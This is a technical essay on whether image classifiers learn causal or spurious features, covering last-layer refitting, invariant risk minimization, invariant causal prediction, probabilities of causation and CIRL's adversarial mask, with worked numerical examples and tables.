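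The refit needs images the network was not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data instead, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and only 80.7% on CelebA. They attribute the loss to the network representing new minority images differently from those it has already fitted.

In a second experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the original last layer and replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. The worst-group accuracy of a network trained on data with the usual 95% correlation rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. Its outputs for a complete picture were also roughly the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. In this network, the bird features were present and in use, but a confusing background outweighed them.

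### Better features or a better last layer?

If Group DRO made a network learn better causal features than ERM does, its advantage should remain after the last layer of each network is refitted. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko et al., 2022) tested this on four image datasets and two text datasets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM and 90.6% for Group DRO before refitting, and 91.1% and 90.0% after. With refitted last layers, none of the robust training methods beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset.

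The refit also did not improve the best Group DRO models, except on a satellite-image dataset where the refit images were closer in date to the test images. Group DRO had evidently already found a nearly optimal last layer. Early stopping also appears to help by improving the last layer, since it raised the worst-group accuracy of several methods before the refit but made little difference after it. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the refit and the highest after it.

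In domain generalization, there may be no single spurious feature to balance. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested how well a refitted last layer could do in this setting with data from the target domain. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier on images from all the domains, including the target. They then tested it on held-out images from the target domain. They call this "cheating" because a real user would not have target-domain data to train on.

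The cheating classifier beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 points. It usually came close to a network trained end to end with the same access to the target, although on a few domains it fell about 5 points short. Most of the accuracy lost in the new domain could therefore be recovered without changing the features.

This is weaker evidence about causal features than the Waterbirds result. A balanced set removes the correlation between bird and background, but a sample from the target domain keeps whatever correlations exist there. If one artist drew most of the giraffes in a collection of sketches, the refitted classifier could identify giraffes by that artist's line style. Rosenfeld and colleagues caution that a representation can be good enough for prediction without corresponding to meaningful features.

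### When training leaves the causal feature weak

Shah and colleagues found that networks did not use photographs of cars and trucks when a digit in the same picture predicted the label perfectly. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this experiment with a network trained from random weights, then fitted a new last layer to test whether the representation still distinguished cars from trucks.

Whether the network contained information about the photograph depended on how often the digit matched the label in training. When it matched in 95% or 99% of the pictures, the refitted layer was almost as accurate as a network trained on the photographs alone. At 100%, it did about as well as a layer fitted to a network trained only on digits, which scored 61.4%. The information was therefore mostly missing at 100%, but present when even one picture in a hundred was an exception. Gradient starvation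 is a plausible explanation, because without exceptions the digit alone can drive the loss almost to zero.

With a simpler causal feature, the decline is gradual. In a five-class version of coloured digits, again without pretraining, worst-group accuracy changed as follows:

| Share of training digits in their class's usual colour | ERM | After the refit |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
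| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any such correlation reached 94.5%. With a 95% correlation, nearly all of ERM's failure was in the last layer, but with a 100% correlation, the representation had also lost some of the shape information.

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang et al., 2023) proves a result that covers both diagnoses. In its model, each input contains a causal feature that disagrees with the label at the same rate in every domain, and a spurious feature whose rate varies. The network is a two-layer convolutional network, with linear units in the simplest case. If the spurious feature is more reliable on average in training, ERM learns both features, but the spurious one grows more at every step. Whether the causal feature becomes strong enough to be useful depends on how long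 training lasts and how well the feature predicts the label.

Methods that continue training the network depend on how well it has already learned the causal feature. Chen and colleagues analysed a penalty that favours features for which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain. When the network had learned both features well, a training step with this penalty strengthened the causal feature and weakened the spurious one. If the network had barely learned the causal feature, the step weakened that feature further.

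Chen and colleagues' remedy, FeAT, trains in rounds. After each round, it splits the training examples into those the network classified correctly and those it didn't. It then trains on the misclassified examples while keeping the earlier classifiers accurate on the rest. On Colored MNIST, with the representations frozen, training with the penalty gave 59.8% test accuracy on ERM features and 70.6% on FeAT features, close to the 72.0% that they give as the ceiling. An ordinary last layer on the FeAT features scored only 17.3%, so even good features need suitable weights.

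On realistic data, the evidence that causal features are missing is much weaker. Chen and colleagues used DFR to compare the features learned by ERM and FeAT on five datasets from WILDS. FeAT's largest gains were about one and a half points. On satellite images, for example, worst-region accuracy rose from 42.0% to 43.5%, and each figure had a standard deviation of more than a point. Either ERM had already learned most of the useful features or FeAT failed to find the others.

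Texture bias is a clearer example of a problem that refitting the last layer only partly corrects. ImageNet networks tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of such a network on images retextured to look like paintings, which raised the share of decisions that followed shape from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on these images gives 81.4%. The features learned from ordinary images supported some reliance on shape, but far less than features learned from the retextured ones.

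### What a linear readout can and cannot show

A linear readout, also called a probe, is a linear classifier fitted to a frozen representation to test what information it contains. DFR is a probe when researchers use it to judge features. A high score means that a weighted sum of the representation's dimensions can predict the label on data like the refit set.

Recovering a feature with a readout doesn't show that the original network used it. In another version of the digit experiment, both halves of the picture were digits, and the simpler digit always matched the label. The network had 0% accuracy on its worst group, yet a readout recovered the harder digit with about 99% accuracy. Removing the spurious feature from the test images, as with the grey backgrounds, is a better test of whether the network uses the causal feature, but it can also mislead. Kirichenko and colleagues point out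 that a blank half might look like a "1", which has fewer white pixels than a "0".

A high score doesn't establish causal sufficiency either. A readout may separate waterbirds from landbirds by their beaks and feet even if the representation lacks other causal information needed in a new domain. The score also doesn't show that the spurious feature is gone. Izmailov and colleagues fitted readouts to predict the background of Waterbirds images instead of the bird, and worst-group accuracy was about 91%. The refit had changed what the classifier relied on, but the representation still contained the background.

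A low score is also ambiguous. Suppose two dimensions each take the value +1 or −1, and the label is their product. Together they determine the label exactly, but no linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right. The refit data can also lower the score. On WILDS's wildlife-camera dataset, DFR on ERM features scored 23.2 on a measure averaged over species, while the ordinary last layer of an ERM network scored 28.2. The features could therefore support a score of at least 28.2, so they don't explain DFR's lower score.

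### Pretraining, exceptions and refit data

The causal features are most reliably present when the network starts from a backbone pretrained on similar material. Kirichenko and colleagues varied where the features came from:

| Training of the features | Waterbirds, worst group after refit | CelebA, worst group after refit |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
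| The dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues found that a larger network scored 94.0% before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after. It had been pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the same bird species. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor main test of whether a method learns good features. CelebA gives better evidence that ordinary training can teach useful features, because its 162,770 images were enough without pretraining, while Waterbirds' 4,795 were not. Rosenfeld and colleagues also found that pretrained features without further training did not ensure good performance on their benchmarks.

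Pretraining can also make up for a lack of exceptions to the spurious correlation in the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues removed both minority groups from the Waterbirds training set, so that the background always matched the bird, and still reached 89.9% after a refit that included minority images. The same test on CelebA gave 89.0%, but it was easier because it removed only the blond men, so a network still had to learn hair colour to tell blond women from other women.

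The evidence suggests that a network trained without pretraining learns the causal features but gives more weight to the spurious ones when the dataset is large and contains some examples that break the spurious correlation. The causal features are more likely to be missing when the spurious feature is perfectly predictive and much simpler than the causal one, as with the digits and photographs. If the dataset is small, the network can learn the features poorly even when some examples break the correlation, as happens with Waterbirds.

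A feature present in the network is useful only if refitting the last layer can find it, which takes suitable examples. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the backbone frozen but uses the validation examples with the highest loss instead of group labels. It adjusts the stored representations of training images until a last layer trained on them does better on those hard examples. On fine-grained tasks such as telling car models apart, the paper reports that this could match or beat ERM using only a pretrained backbone, while DFR improved less. A disappointing DFR score on such tasks may reflect how the last layer was fitted more than the features.

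The minority examples must also resemble those in later use. Jo and colleagues changed how minority images were divided between training and test, and reported that existing robust methods failed when the two sets differed. Very small minority groups also make the choice of settings unreliable, as Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*.

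## Can data show which features are causal?

Refitting the last layer worked on Waterbirds because the researchers already knew that the background was spurious and could balance the refit data accordingly. Without that knowledge, an algorithm must infer from the data which features are stably related to the label. It cannot identify them from a single dataset without further assumptions, but it sometimes can with data from several domains.

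### Why one pooled dataset is not enough

In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training domains, while the colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Anyone who sees the domains separately can tell that only the shape has a constant relation to the label. When the domains are pooled, the colour agrees 85% of the time and the shape 75%, and nothing in the data shows that the colour's agreement varies between domains.

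Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show this with a second process that produces exactly the same pooled data but makes the colour the stable feature:

| | Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape stable, domain 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Shape stable, domain 2 | 75% | 90% |
| Colour stable, domain 1 | 80% | 85% |
| Colour stable, domain 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, pooled | 75% | 85% |

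Under both processes, the two cues are independent among examples with the same label. Both cues are therefore right in 63.75% of the pooled examples, only the shape in 11.25%, only the colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that receives only the pooled examples cannot tell which process produced them, so a classifier that suits one process will fail under the other.

Lin and colleagues tested this by building a version of Colored MNIST with a stable colour. In each test domain, the unstable feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time:

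| Method | Domain labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimization | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL uses an ERM network to infer which domain each example came from, assuming that the network relies mainly on the spurious feature. This is true in the original dataset, but in the new one the stable feature is the stronger cue, so EIIL wrongly discards it. LfF, which learns from the mistakes of an initial network, did well only when the colour was stable.

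Lin and colleagues also prove a general version. For a pooled distribution of this kind, they can construct another process that yields the same data but has different stable features, including at least one that was spurious in the original. Methods without domain labels can still work, but only if their built-in assumptions suit the data, which cannot be confirmed from the pooled data.

Side information, such as the time or place of each photograph, can replace domain labels. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, is a form of adversarial training. The adversary sorts the examples into domains so that the network's features look as unstable as possible, while the network learns features that remain stable.

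The adversary can use only the side information to sort the images into domains. If it could also use the shapes and labels, it could put every image whose shape agrees with its label into one domain and the rest into another, which would make the shape look unstable too.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison between domains into a statistical test. Their method, invariant causal prediction, applies to a table of measured variables, one of which is the target Y:

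1. For every subset of the other variables, including the empty one, fit a regression of Y on that subset.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in every domain. Reject the subset if they differ.
3. Report the variables that appear in every subset that survived.

For example, suppose that C is a cause of Y and E is an effect:

Y = C + noise

E = Y + noise

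Both noise terms have variance 1. The variance of C is 1 in the first domain and 3 in the second, and nothing else changes. With unlimited data, the regressions give:

| Predictors | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Error variance 2 | Error variance 4 | Rejected |
| C | Coefficient 1, error variance 1 | The same | Accepted |
| E | Coefficient 0.67, error variance 0.67 | Coefficient 0.80, error variance 0.80 | Rejected |
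| C and E | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5, error variance 0.5 | The same | Accepted |

The method's last step keeps only the variables in both accepted subsets, so it reports C. This step drops the effect E, which was accepted alongside C because Y produces E the same way in both domains.

If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the reported variables are all true causes with at least 95% probability. This is because the set of true causes passes its own test with at least that probability, and when it does, any variable that appears in every passing subset must be a true cause.

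Invariant causal prediction protects against spurious features but doesn't ensure causal sufficiency, because it can miss causal features. If only the noise in E had changed between the domains, the empty subset would also have passed the invariance test, and the method would have reported no features. The same happens whenever there is only one domain.

Finding every cause takes more varied data. Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, every cause can be found if each variable other than Y has a domain in which an intervention sets that variable alone to a value different from its usual mean. In some graphs, a single intervention on the right cause is enough. An intervention on an effect of Y can only rule out that effect as a cause.

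The basic method assumes that the differences between domains don't change Y's own equation or noise, and that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. It also has to search through subsets of the variables, and 20 variables have about a million subsets. Photographs present a more basic problem because their measured variables are pixels, and no single pixel is a plausible cause of the label "giraffe", so a method for images has to learn the features as well as test them.

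### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, train a network to compute a representation for which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain. Write Φ for the part of the network that computes the representation, w for the final classifier and R_e for the average loss in domain e. The objective has two levels:

minimize over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ)

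subject to: in every training domain e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w

For the usual losses, the constraint means that a given value of the representation predicts the same average label in every domain where it occurs. A representation of shape satisfies this, but a representation of colour does not, because red should give 80% confidence in the label in one domain and 90% in the other.

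Solving this exactly would require finding the best classifier in every domain each time Φ changes. The practical version, known as IRMv1, fixes the final classifier as multiplication by 1 and adds a penalty:

minimize over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the network's outputs up or down would lower the loss in that domain. If it is zero in every domain, rescaling the outputs would not lower the loss in any of them.

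A predictor that uses only the colour and fits the pooled data is 85% confident in every answer, which corresponds to log-odds of ±1.73. This is too confident for one domain and not confident enough for the other. The derivative is the size of the output times the gap between confidence and accuracy:

80% domain: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) ≈ 0.087

90% domain: 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) ≈ −0.087

The squares add up to a penalty of about 0.015. A predictor that uses only the shape is 75% confident and 75% accurate in both domains, so its penalty is zero. But its total cross-entropy loss over the two domains is 1.12, compared with 0.85 for the colour. The shape therefore gives a lower penalised loss only if λ is above about 19.

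On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues reported the following results:

| Method | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of a network that never saw the colour. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the settings for IRMv1 were chosen partly by performance on the test domain, while those for ERM were arbitrary. They reran the experiment with a squared-error loss and 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 still generally had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But choosing its settings by the training objective, as a real user would have to, gave a network with a higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

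A predictor that gives the same output for every picture is invariant, and training can produce such a predictor. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that one way of optimizing IRMv1 gave a loss of 0.69 on two variants of Colored MNIST, in both training and test. This is approximately ln 2, the loss of a classifier that assigns 50% probability to each label. A different optimizer avoided this result on the training data, but the test loss on one of the variants was still 0.69.

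### Too few domains

A combination of unstable features can look stable when there are only a few domains. Suppose the background has two features, greenness and brightness. Each varies with variance 1 around a mean that is positive for one label and equally negative for the other. In the first training domain, the means are ±3 for greenness and ±1 for brightness. In the second, they are ±1 for greenness and ±3 for brightness.

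Neither feature is stable by itself, but their sum has a mean of ±4 and the same variance in both domains. The best classifier for the sum is therefore the same in both, so the constraint doesn't exclude the sum. Adding the sum to the causal features lowers the training loss, so the objective favours it. In a new domain where both correlations are reversed, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training domain with means of ±2 and ±1 would have ruled out the sum and every other weighted combination of the two features.

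*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves the general rule for Gaussian features mixed linearly to form the input, with unlimited data from each domain. If there are more training domains than dimensions of unstable features, the best solution under the invariance constraint uses only stable features, except in degenerate cases. With as many domains or fewer, some solution that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best stable one. Sometimes a solution that uses only unstable features also has a lower error than the best stable one.

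Colored MNIST is the favourable case because it has two training domains and only one unstable feature. PACS has three training domains, but its photographs, paintings and cartoons surely differ along more than two dimensions.

If the features mix nonlinearly, more domains may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the stable features for inputs close to the training data and keeps all the features for other inputs. It matches the ideal predictor on nearly all the training data, and its penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of unstable dimensions grows. In a sufficiently different domain, it behaves like ERM on almost every input. This proves that a low penalty doesn't guarantee invariance in other domains, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent would find such a representation.

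How the domains vary also matters. Kamath and colleagues give an example where even infinitely many training domains fail to reveal the right invariances, because the pattern changes outside the range they cover. When the probabilities vary smoothly enough (specifically, analytically) and the inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two distinct domains are enough for the exact constraint.

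### What the penalty misses

The IRMv1 penalty checks only the overall scale of the outputs in each domain. Kamath and colleagues found that some predictors pass this check even though the original constraint would exclude them.

In their example, labels are +1 or −1. The shape is wrong 10% of the time in every domain, while the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training domain and 25% in the other. In the test domain, it is wrong 90% of the time. The ideal invariant predictor ignores the colour and outputs 0.8 or −0.8 according to the shape. With a very large λ, the penalized version instead learns to output 0.956 in the direction of the shape when the colour agrees and 0.294 when it doesn't. The losses below are half the mean squared error:

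| Predictor | Training, colour wrong 20% | Training, colour wrong 25% | Test, colour wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Penalized version | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

In the domain where the colour is wrong 20% of the time, the best possible outputs are 0.946 when the cues agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The penalized version's outputs are slightly too large when the cues agree and too small when they disagree. These two errors cancel in the derivative, so rescaling all the outputs would not help and the penalty is zero. The same cancellation happens in the other training domain. Adding more domains does not fix the problem, as long as the colour is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

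All three predictors choose the label by shape, so their accuracy is 90% everywhere and the failure is in their confidence. The failure was milder in practice. When Kamath and colleagues trained ordinary networks on a version of Colored MNIST with these proportions, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

Limited data cause another problem, because no feature in real data has exactly the same frequencies in every domain. When the shape was wrong exactly 25% of the time in each of three domains, the version that requires every derivative to be exactly zero recovered the shape. Kamath and colleagues then imitated random sampling by changing the error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similar small changes for the colour, and the same version learned to output zero for every input. Someone therefore has to choose how much variation to tolerate, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled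 way to set λ.

### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Another approach is to estimate how strongly each feature determines the label. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, do this with Judea Pearl's probabilities of causation, using one dataset and no domain labels. Besides the probability of sufficiency (PS), which concerns adding a feature, they use the probability of necessity (PN), the chance that removing the feature would make a correct label incorrect:

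PN = P(Y would be 0 if the feature were 0 | feature = 1, Y = 1)

Wang and Jordan use sufficiency to detect spurious features and necessity to detect redundant ones. A dog's face is sufficient for the label "dog", while grass is not. In a simplified world where all dogs have four legs, adding "four legs" to a representation that already includes the face is unnecessary.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, combines the two. It is the chance that the label would be 1 with the feature and 0 without it. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026), which applies the measure to networks that learn new classes over time, writes it as a weighted sum:

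PNS = PS × P(feature = 0, Y = 0) + PN × P(feature = 1, Y = 1)

Estimating PNS also takes assumptions. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) looks for stable features with a high PNS and uses a formula that needs only ordinary conditional probabilities:

PNS = P(Y = 1 | feature = 1) − P(Y = 1 | feature = 0)

This is correct under two conditions, exogeneity and monotonicity. Exogeneity, as defined in *Seeking the Sufficiency and Necessity Causal Features in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2024), means that setting the feature by intervention gives the same label probabilities as observing it. Monotonicity means that adding the feature never changes a label from 1 to 0. Without monotonicity, the difference equals the share of cases in which the label follows the feature minus the share in which it does the opposite.

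Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of giraffes and other animals:

| Feature | Share of giraffes with it | Share of others with it | Difference formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs in view | 100% | 80% | 0.56 − 0 = 0.56 |
| Giraffe's head in view | 60% | 0% | 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 |
| Long neck in view | 95% | 5% | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 |
| Grass | 90% | 10% | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

The formula gives sensible scores to the first three features. Four legs are necessary but far from sufficient, and the head is sufficient but often out of view. But grass scores 0.80. Its true PNS is zero, because adding or removing grass never changes which animal is in the picture. Exogeneity fails for grass because the photo's location influences both the grass and the animal. The formula can therefore distinguish spurious features from causal ones only if something else has already excluded such common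 causes.

Probability of sufficiency is different from causal sufficiency. The head's probability of sufficiency can be as high as 1, but a representation that encodes only the head is not causally sufficient, because it has no information about the 40% of giraffes whose heads are out of view.

Wang and Jordan justify their assumptions by how people label images. If annotators use only the picture to choose a label, the picture determines the label, and no outside factor influences both. The parts of a picture still tend to occur together, so Wang and Jordan define adding grass as changing the pixels while holding the overall design of the image fixed. This intervention differs from comparing photographs with and without grass, and estimating the effect of adding grass requires further conditions.

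These assumptions let the approach avoid Lin and colleagues' impossibility result. They don't hold in Colored MNIST, where the colour is assigned after the label and depends on it.

If monotonicity fails, even a perfect experiment gives only a range for the PNS. Suppose the label is 1 in 70% of cases with the feature and in 40% without it. The PNS could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites examples by Pearl in which data determine only a range for the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. *Unifying Invariance and Spuriousity for Graph Out-of-Distribution* (2024) mentions the criticism that such ranges are too wide to be useful.

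### Causes or stable effects?

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a predictor is invariant under every valid intervention only if it uses the direct causes of the label and nothing else. A valid intervention can change anything except the average relation between the label and its direct causes, as long as the label's noise stays within a finite range. Real domains usually differ in fewer ways, so the label's relation to some of its effects may also be stable.

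The features that best predict a label within one domain are its Markov blanket, the smallest set that makes every other variable useless for predicting the label. In a causal graph, this set normally consists of the label's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. For a tumour, it might include smoking (a cause), a shadow on an X-ray (an effect), and the X-ray's exposure (another cause of the shadow), which doesn't help predict the tumour by itself but helps in interpreting the shadow.

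If the causal graph is known, we can use it to find which sets of features are stable, meaning that they have the same relation to the label Y in every domain. We add a variable D for the domain, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism or distribution changes between domains. A set of features is stable if it blocks all paths between D and Y. Including a common cause or a variable in the middle of a causal chain blocks the path through it, while including a common effect of two variables opens a path between them.

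With a cause C, an effect E and a hidden variable H, the rule gives:

| What changes between domains | Graph | Stable sets |
|---|---|---|
| The cause | D → C → Y → E | C, or C and E |
| The cause and the effect | D → C → Y → E ← D | C |
| The cause, which shares a hidden cause with the label | D → C → Y, with C ← H → Y | None |
| The label's own mechanism | D → Y | None |

The third row shows that even a true cause can have an unstable relation to the label. The rule also determines when the whole Markov blanket is safe. If hospitals differ only in the exposure of their X-rays, a model that receives both the shadow and the exposure can rely on them, but the relation between the shadow alone and the label changes from one hospital to the next.

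Using a stable effect of Y as a feature can make predictions much more accurate. In the earlier regression example, predicting Y from C alone gives an error variance of 1, while using both C and E gives 0.5. If the variance of the noise in E later rises from 1 to v, the error variance of the original rule using both features becomes (1 + v) / 4. That rule remains better than using C alone until v reaches 3. At v = 9, its error variance is 2.5, so using C alone would have been much safer. The choice therefore depends on how much the effect's relationship to Y might change, which the training domains may not show.

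For images, it isn't clear which features are causes. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss two views of handwritten digits. In one, the writer's intention produces the pixels, so the label causes the pixels. In the other, an annotator chooses the label by looking at the pixels, so the pixels cause the label. The theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues applies under both views because it requires only that some features keep a fixed relation to the label.

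The causal direction is clearer when the label comes from a biopsy and the input is an X-ray. The tumour produces the shadow on the X-ray, so a rule that allowed only causes of the label would discard the feature that a radiologist looks for. The definition of causal factors used here includes the shadow as long as its relation to the tumour stays the same across domains.

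## How does an adversarial mask push a representation towards causal sufficiency?

Lv and colleagues try to learn causal features from images without first working out which features are causal. Their algorithm, CIRL (Causality Inspired Representation Learning), trains a network to compute a representation with three properties that they expect causal factors to have:

- It is separate from the non-causal factors, so changing the style of a picture leaves it unchanged.
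- Its dimensions are jointly independent, so none carries information about another.
- It is causally sufficient, so together the dimensions contain all the causal information about the label.

CIRL has one module for each property. The first alters the style of the training images, and the second compares the representations of the original and altered images. The third, the adversarial mask, identifies dimensions that contribute little to the prediction so that the network can put more information into them.

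### Changing the style and keeping the outlines

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Writing A(x) for the amplitudes of an image x and P(x) for the phases, the transform is

F(x) = A(x) × e^(iP(x))

The amplitudes don't record where anything is. If you slide a picture sideways and let whatever leaves one edge re-enter at the other, only the phases change.

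CIRL takes its way of altering images from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*. For each training image x, the program picks a second training image x′ at random and mixes the amplitudes:

Â(x) = (1 − λ) A(x) + λ A(x′), with λ drawn at random between 0 and η

It then combines the mixed amplitudes with the original phases and reverses the transform. If a wave has amplitude 10 in a photo and 4 in a cartoon, λ = 0.5 gives it amplitude 7. The new image keeps the photo's outlines and label but takes on some of the cartoon's contrast, texture and colour balance.

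Amplitude mixing is based on the assumption that an image's phases carry the information that identifies an object. Xu and colleagues rebuilt images from their phases, giving every wave the same amplitude. The objects remained recognizable and looked like edge drawings. Training on these images instead of the originals improved accuracy in 11 of 16 combinations of training and test domain in PACS, while training on amplitudes alone improved it in only one.

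Xu and colleagues also give an argument for why mixing makes a classifier rely less on amplitude. Suppose that mixing makes a feature fluctuate with variance v, and that the classifier gives this feature weight w. For two labels, the fluctuation adds roughly

½ × p(1 − p) × w² × v

to the average loss, where p is the predicted probability of the correct label. With p = 0.9, w = 2 and v = 1, that is 0.18. Reducing w lowers this cost, while a feature that mixing leaves alone has no such cost. At p = 0.99 the cost is only 0.02, so the pressure fades as the network becomes confident. The argument covers a linear classifier and assumes that each feature comes either from the phases or from the amplitudes.

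Lv and colleagues call this step a causal intervention on the non-causal factors U, but it is one only to the extent that U consists of amplitudes. In the giraffe example, this can fail in two ways. First, the pattern of a giraffe's coat depends partly on amplitude, so mixing may suppress a causal feature. Networks that Xu and colleagues trained on phase-only cartoons lost 11.5 points on photos, which suggests that amplitudes carry useful information there. Second, the grass is non-causal but also has outlines, so mixing may change its colour and texture without moving the blades or the horizon.

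### Making the dimensions stable and uncorrelated

The second module works on a batch of images at a time. The network computes an N-dimensional representation of each original image and of its altered version, and the program standardizes each dimension to mean 0 and variance 1. It then computes a matrix C, in which C_ij is the correlation between dimension i in the originals and dimension j in the altered images. The factorization loss is

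L_fac = ½ Σ_ij (C_ij − I_ij)²

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For two dimensions, C might be

| | Dimension 1, altered | Dimension 2, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1, original | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Dimension 2, original | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Mixing barely changes dimension 1 but changes dimension 2 a great deal, perhaps because dimension 2 responds to colour. Dimension 2 contributes most of the loss, which is ½ × (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.64) = 0.415. Lowering the loss makes dimension 2 more stable and removes the overlap between the two dimensions.

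Zero correlation is weaker than the independence that Lv and colleagues want. A dimension that varies symmetrically around zero has no correlation with its own square, although it determines the square completely. The correlation estimates are also noisy. In a batch of 16 images, the size Lv and colleagues report for PACS, two unrelated dimensions typically show a correlation of about 0.26, positive or negative, by chance. A 512-by-512 correlation matrix computed from 16 images cannot equal the identity matrix, so the loss can push the network in the right direction on average but never reaches zero on a batch.

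### Who minimizes what

A network can satisfy the factorization loss with dimensions unrelated to the label. The ordinary label loss helps, but once a few dimensions predict the label well, it does little to improve the others. The third module is meant to prevent this.

The masker is a small network that reads the representation r of an image and gives each dimension a score z_j. The scores are positive and add up to 1. From them the program draws a mask m that keeps a share κ of the dimensions, 60% on PACS. Simply keeping the highest scores would not let gradient descent train the masker, because a small change in a score usually leaves such a selection unchanged. CIRL therefore uses the Gumbel-Softmax trick, which replaces a random selection with a smooth approximation to it:

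m_j = max over l = 1, …, k of exp((ln z_j + ξ_jl) / t) / Σ_i exp((ln z_i + ξ_il) / t)

Here k is κN rounded down, and the temperature t is 0.5. Each ξ is −ln(−ln u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each of the k rounds approximately selects one dimension, and dimensions with higher scores are more likely to be selected. Taking the maximum over the rounds merges them into one mask.

The number of mask values near 1 is probably well below the κN that Lv and colleagues describe, because the rounds are independent and can select the same dimension twice. With 512 equal scores and κ = 60%, 307 rounds would select about 231 different dimensions, or 45%. Uneven scores would produce more repeats and lower that share further.

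The selected dimensions are called superior and the rest inferior. Each set has its own classifier:

L_sup = loss(h₁(r ⊙ m), y)

L_inf = loss(h₂(r ⊙ (1 − m)), y)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying dimension by dimension, and CIRL adds up each loss over the original and the altered image. The training objectives are

network and both classifiers: minimize L_sup + L_inf + τ L_fac

masker: minimize L_sup − L_inf

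where τ is a constant that Lv and colleagues set to 5 on PACS. Broken down by component:

| Component | Superior loss | Inferior loss | Factorization loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that computes r | Minimizes | Minimizes | Minimizes |
| Classifier h₁ | Minimizes | | |
| Classifier h₂ | | Minimizes | |
| Masker | Minimizes | Maximizes | |

The masker is the adversary in training. It learns to divide the dimensions so that the second classifier receives as little information about the label as possible, and the network in turn learns to make even those dimensions predict the label.

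### One pass with five dimensions

Suppose the task is to tell giraffes from horses, and the network represents a photo of a giraffe with five numbers: 2.0 for the neck, 1.0 for the legs, 1.5 for the grass, 0.5 for the head and 0.2 for a dimension that encodes very little. For simplicity, both classifiers add up the numbers they receive, and the total s is the log-odds of "giraffe". The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−s)). Amplitude mixing leaves all five numbers unchanged in this example, so we only need to follow the original image.

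With κ = 60%, the masker selects three dimensions, assuming no repeats. Three of its ten options are:

| Superior dimensions | Superior loss | Inferior loss | Masker's objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck, legs, grass | 0.011 | 0.403 | −0.392 |
| Neck, legs, head | 0.030 | 0.168 | −0.138 |
| Grass, head, nearly empty dimension | 0.105 | 0.049 | 0.056 |

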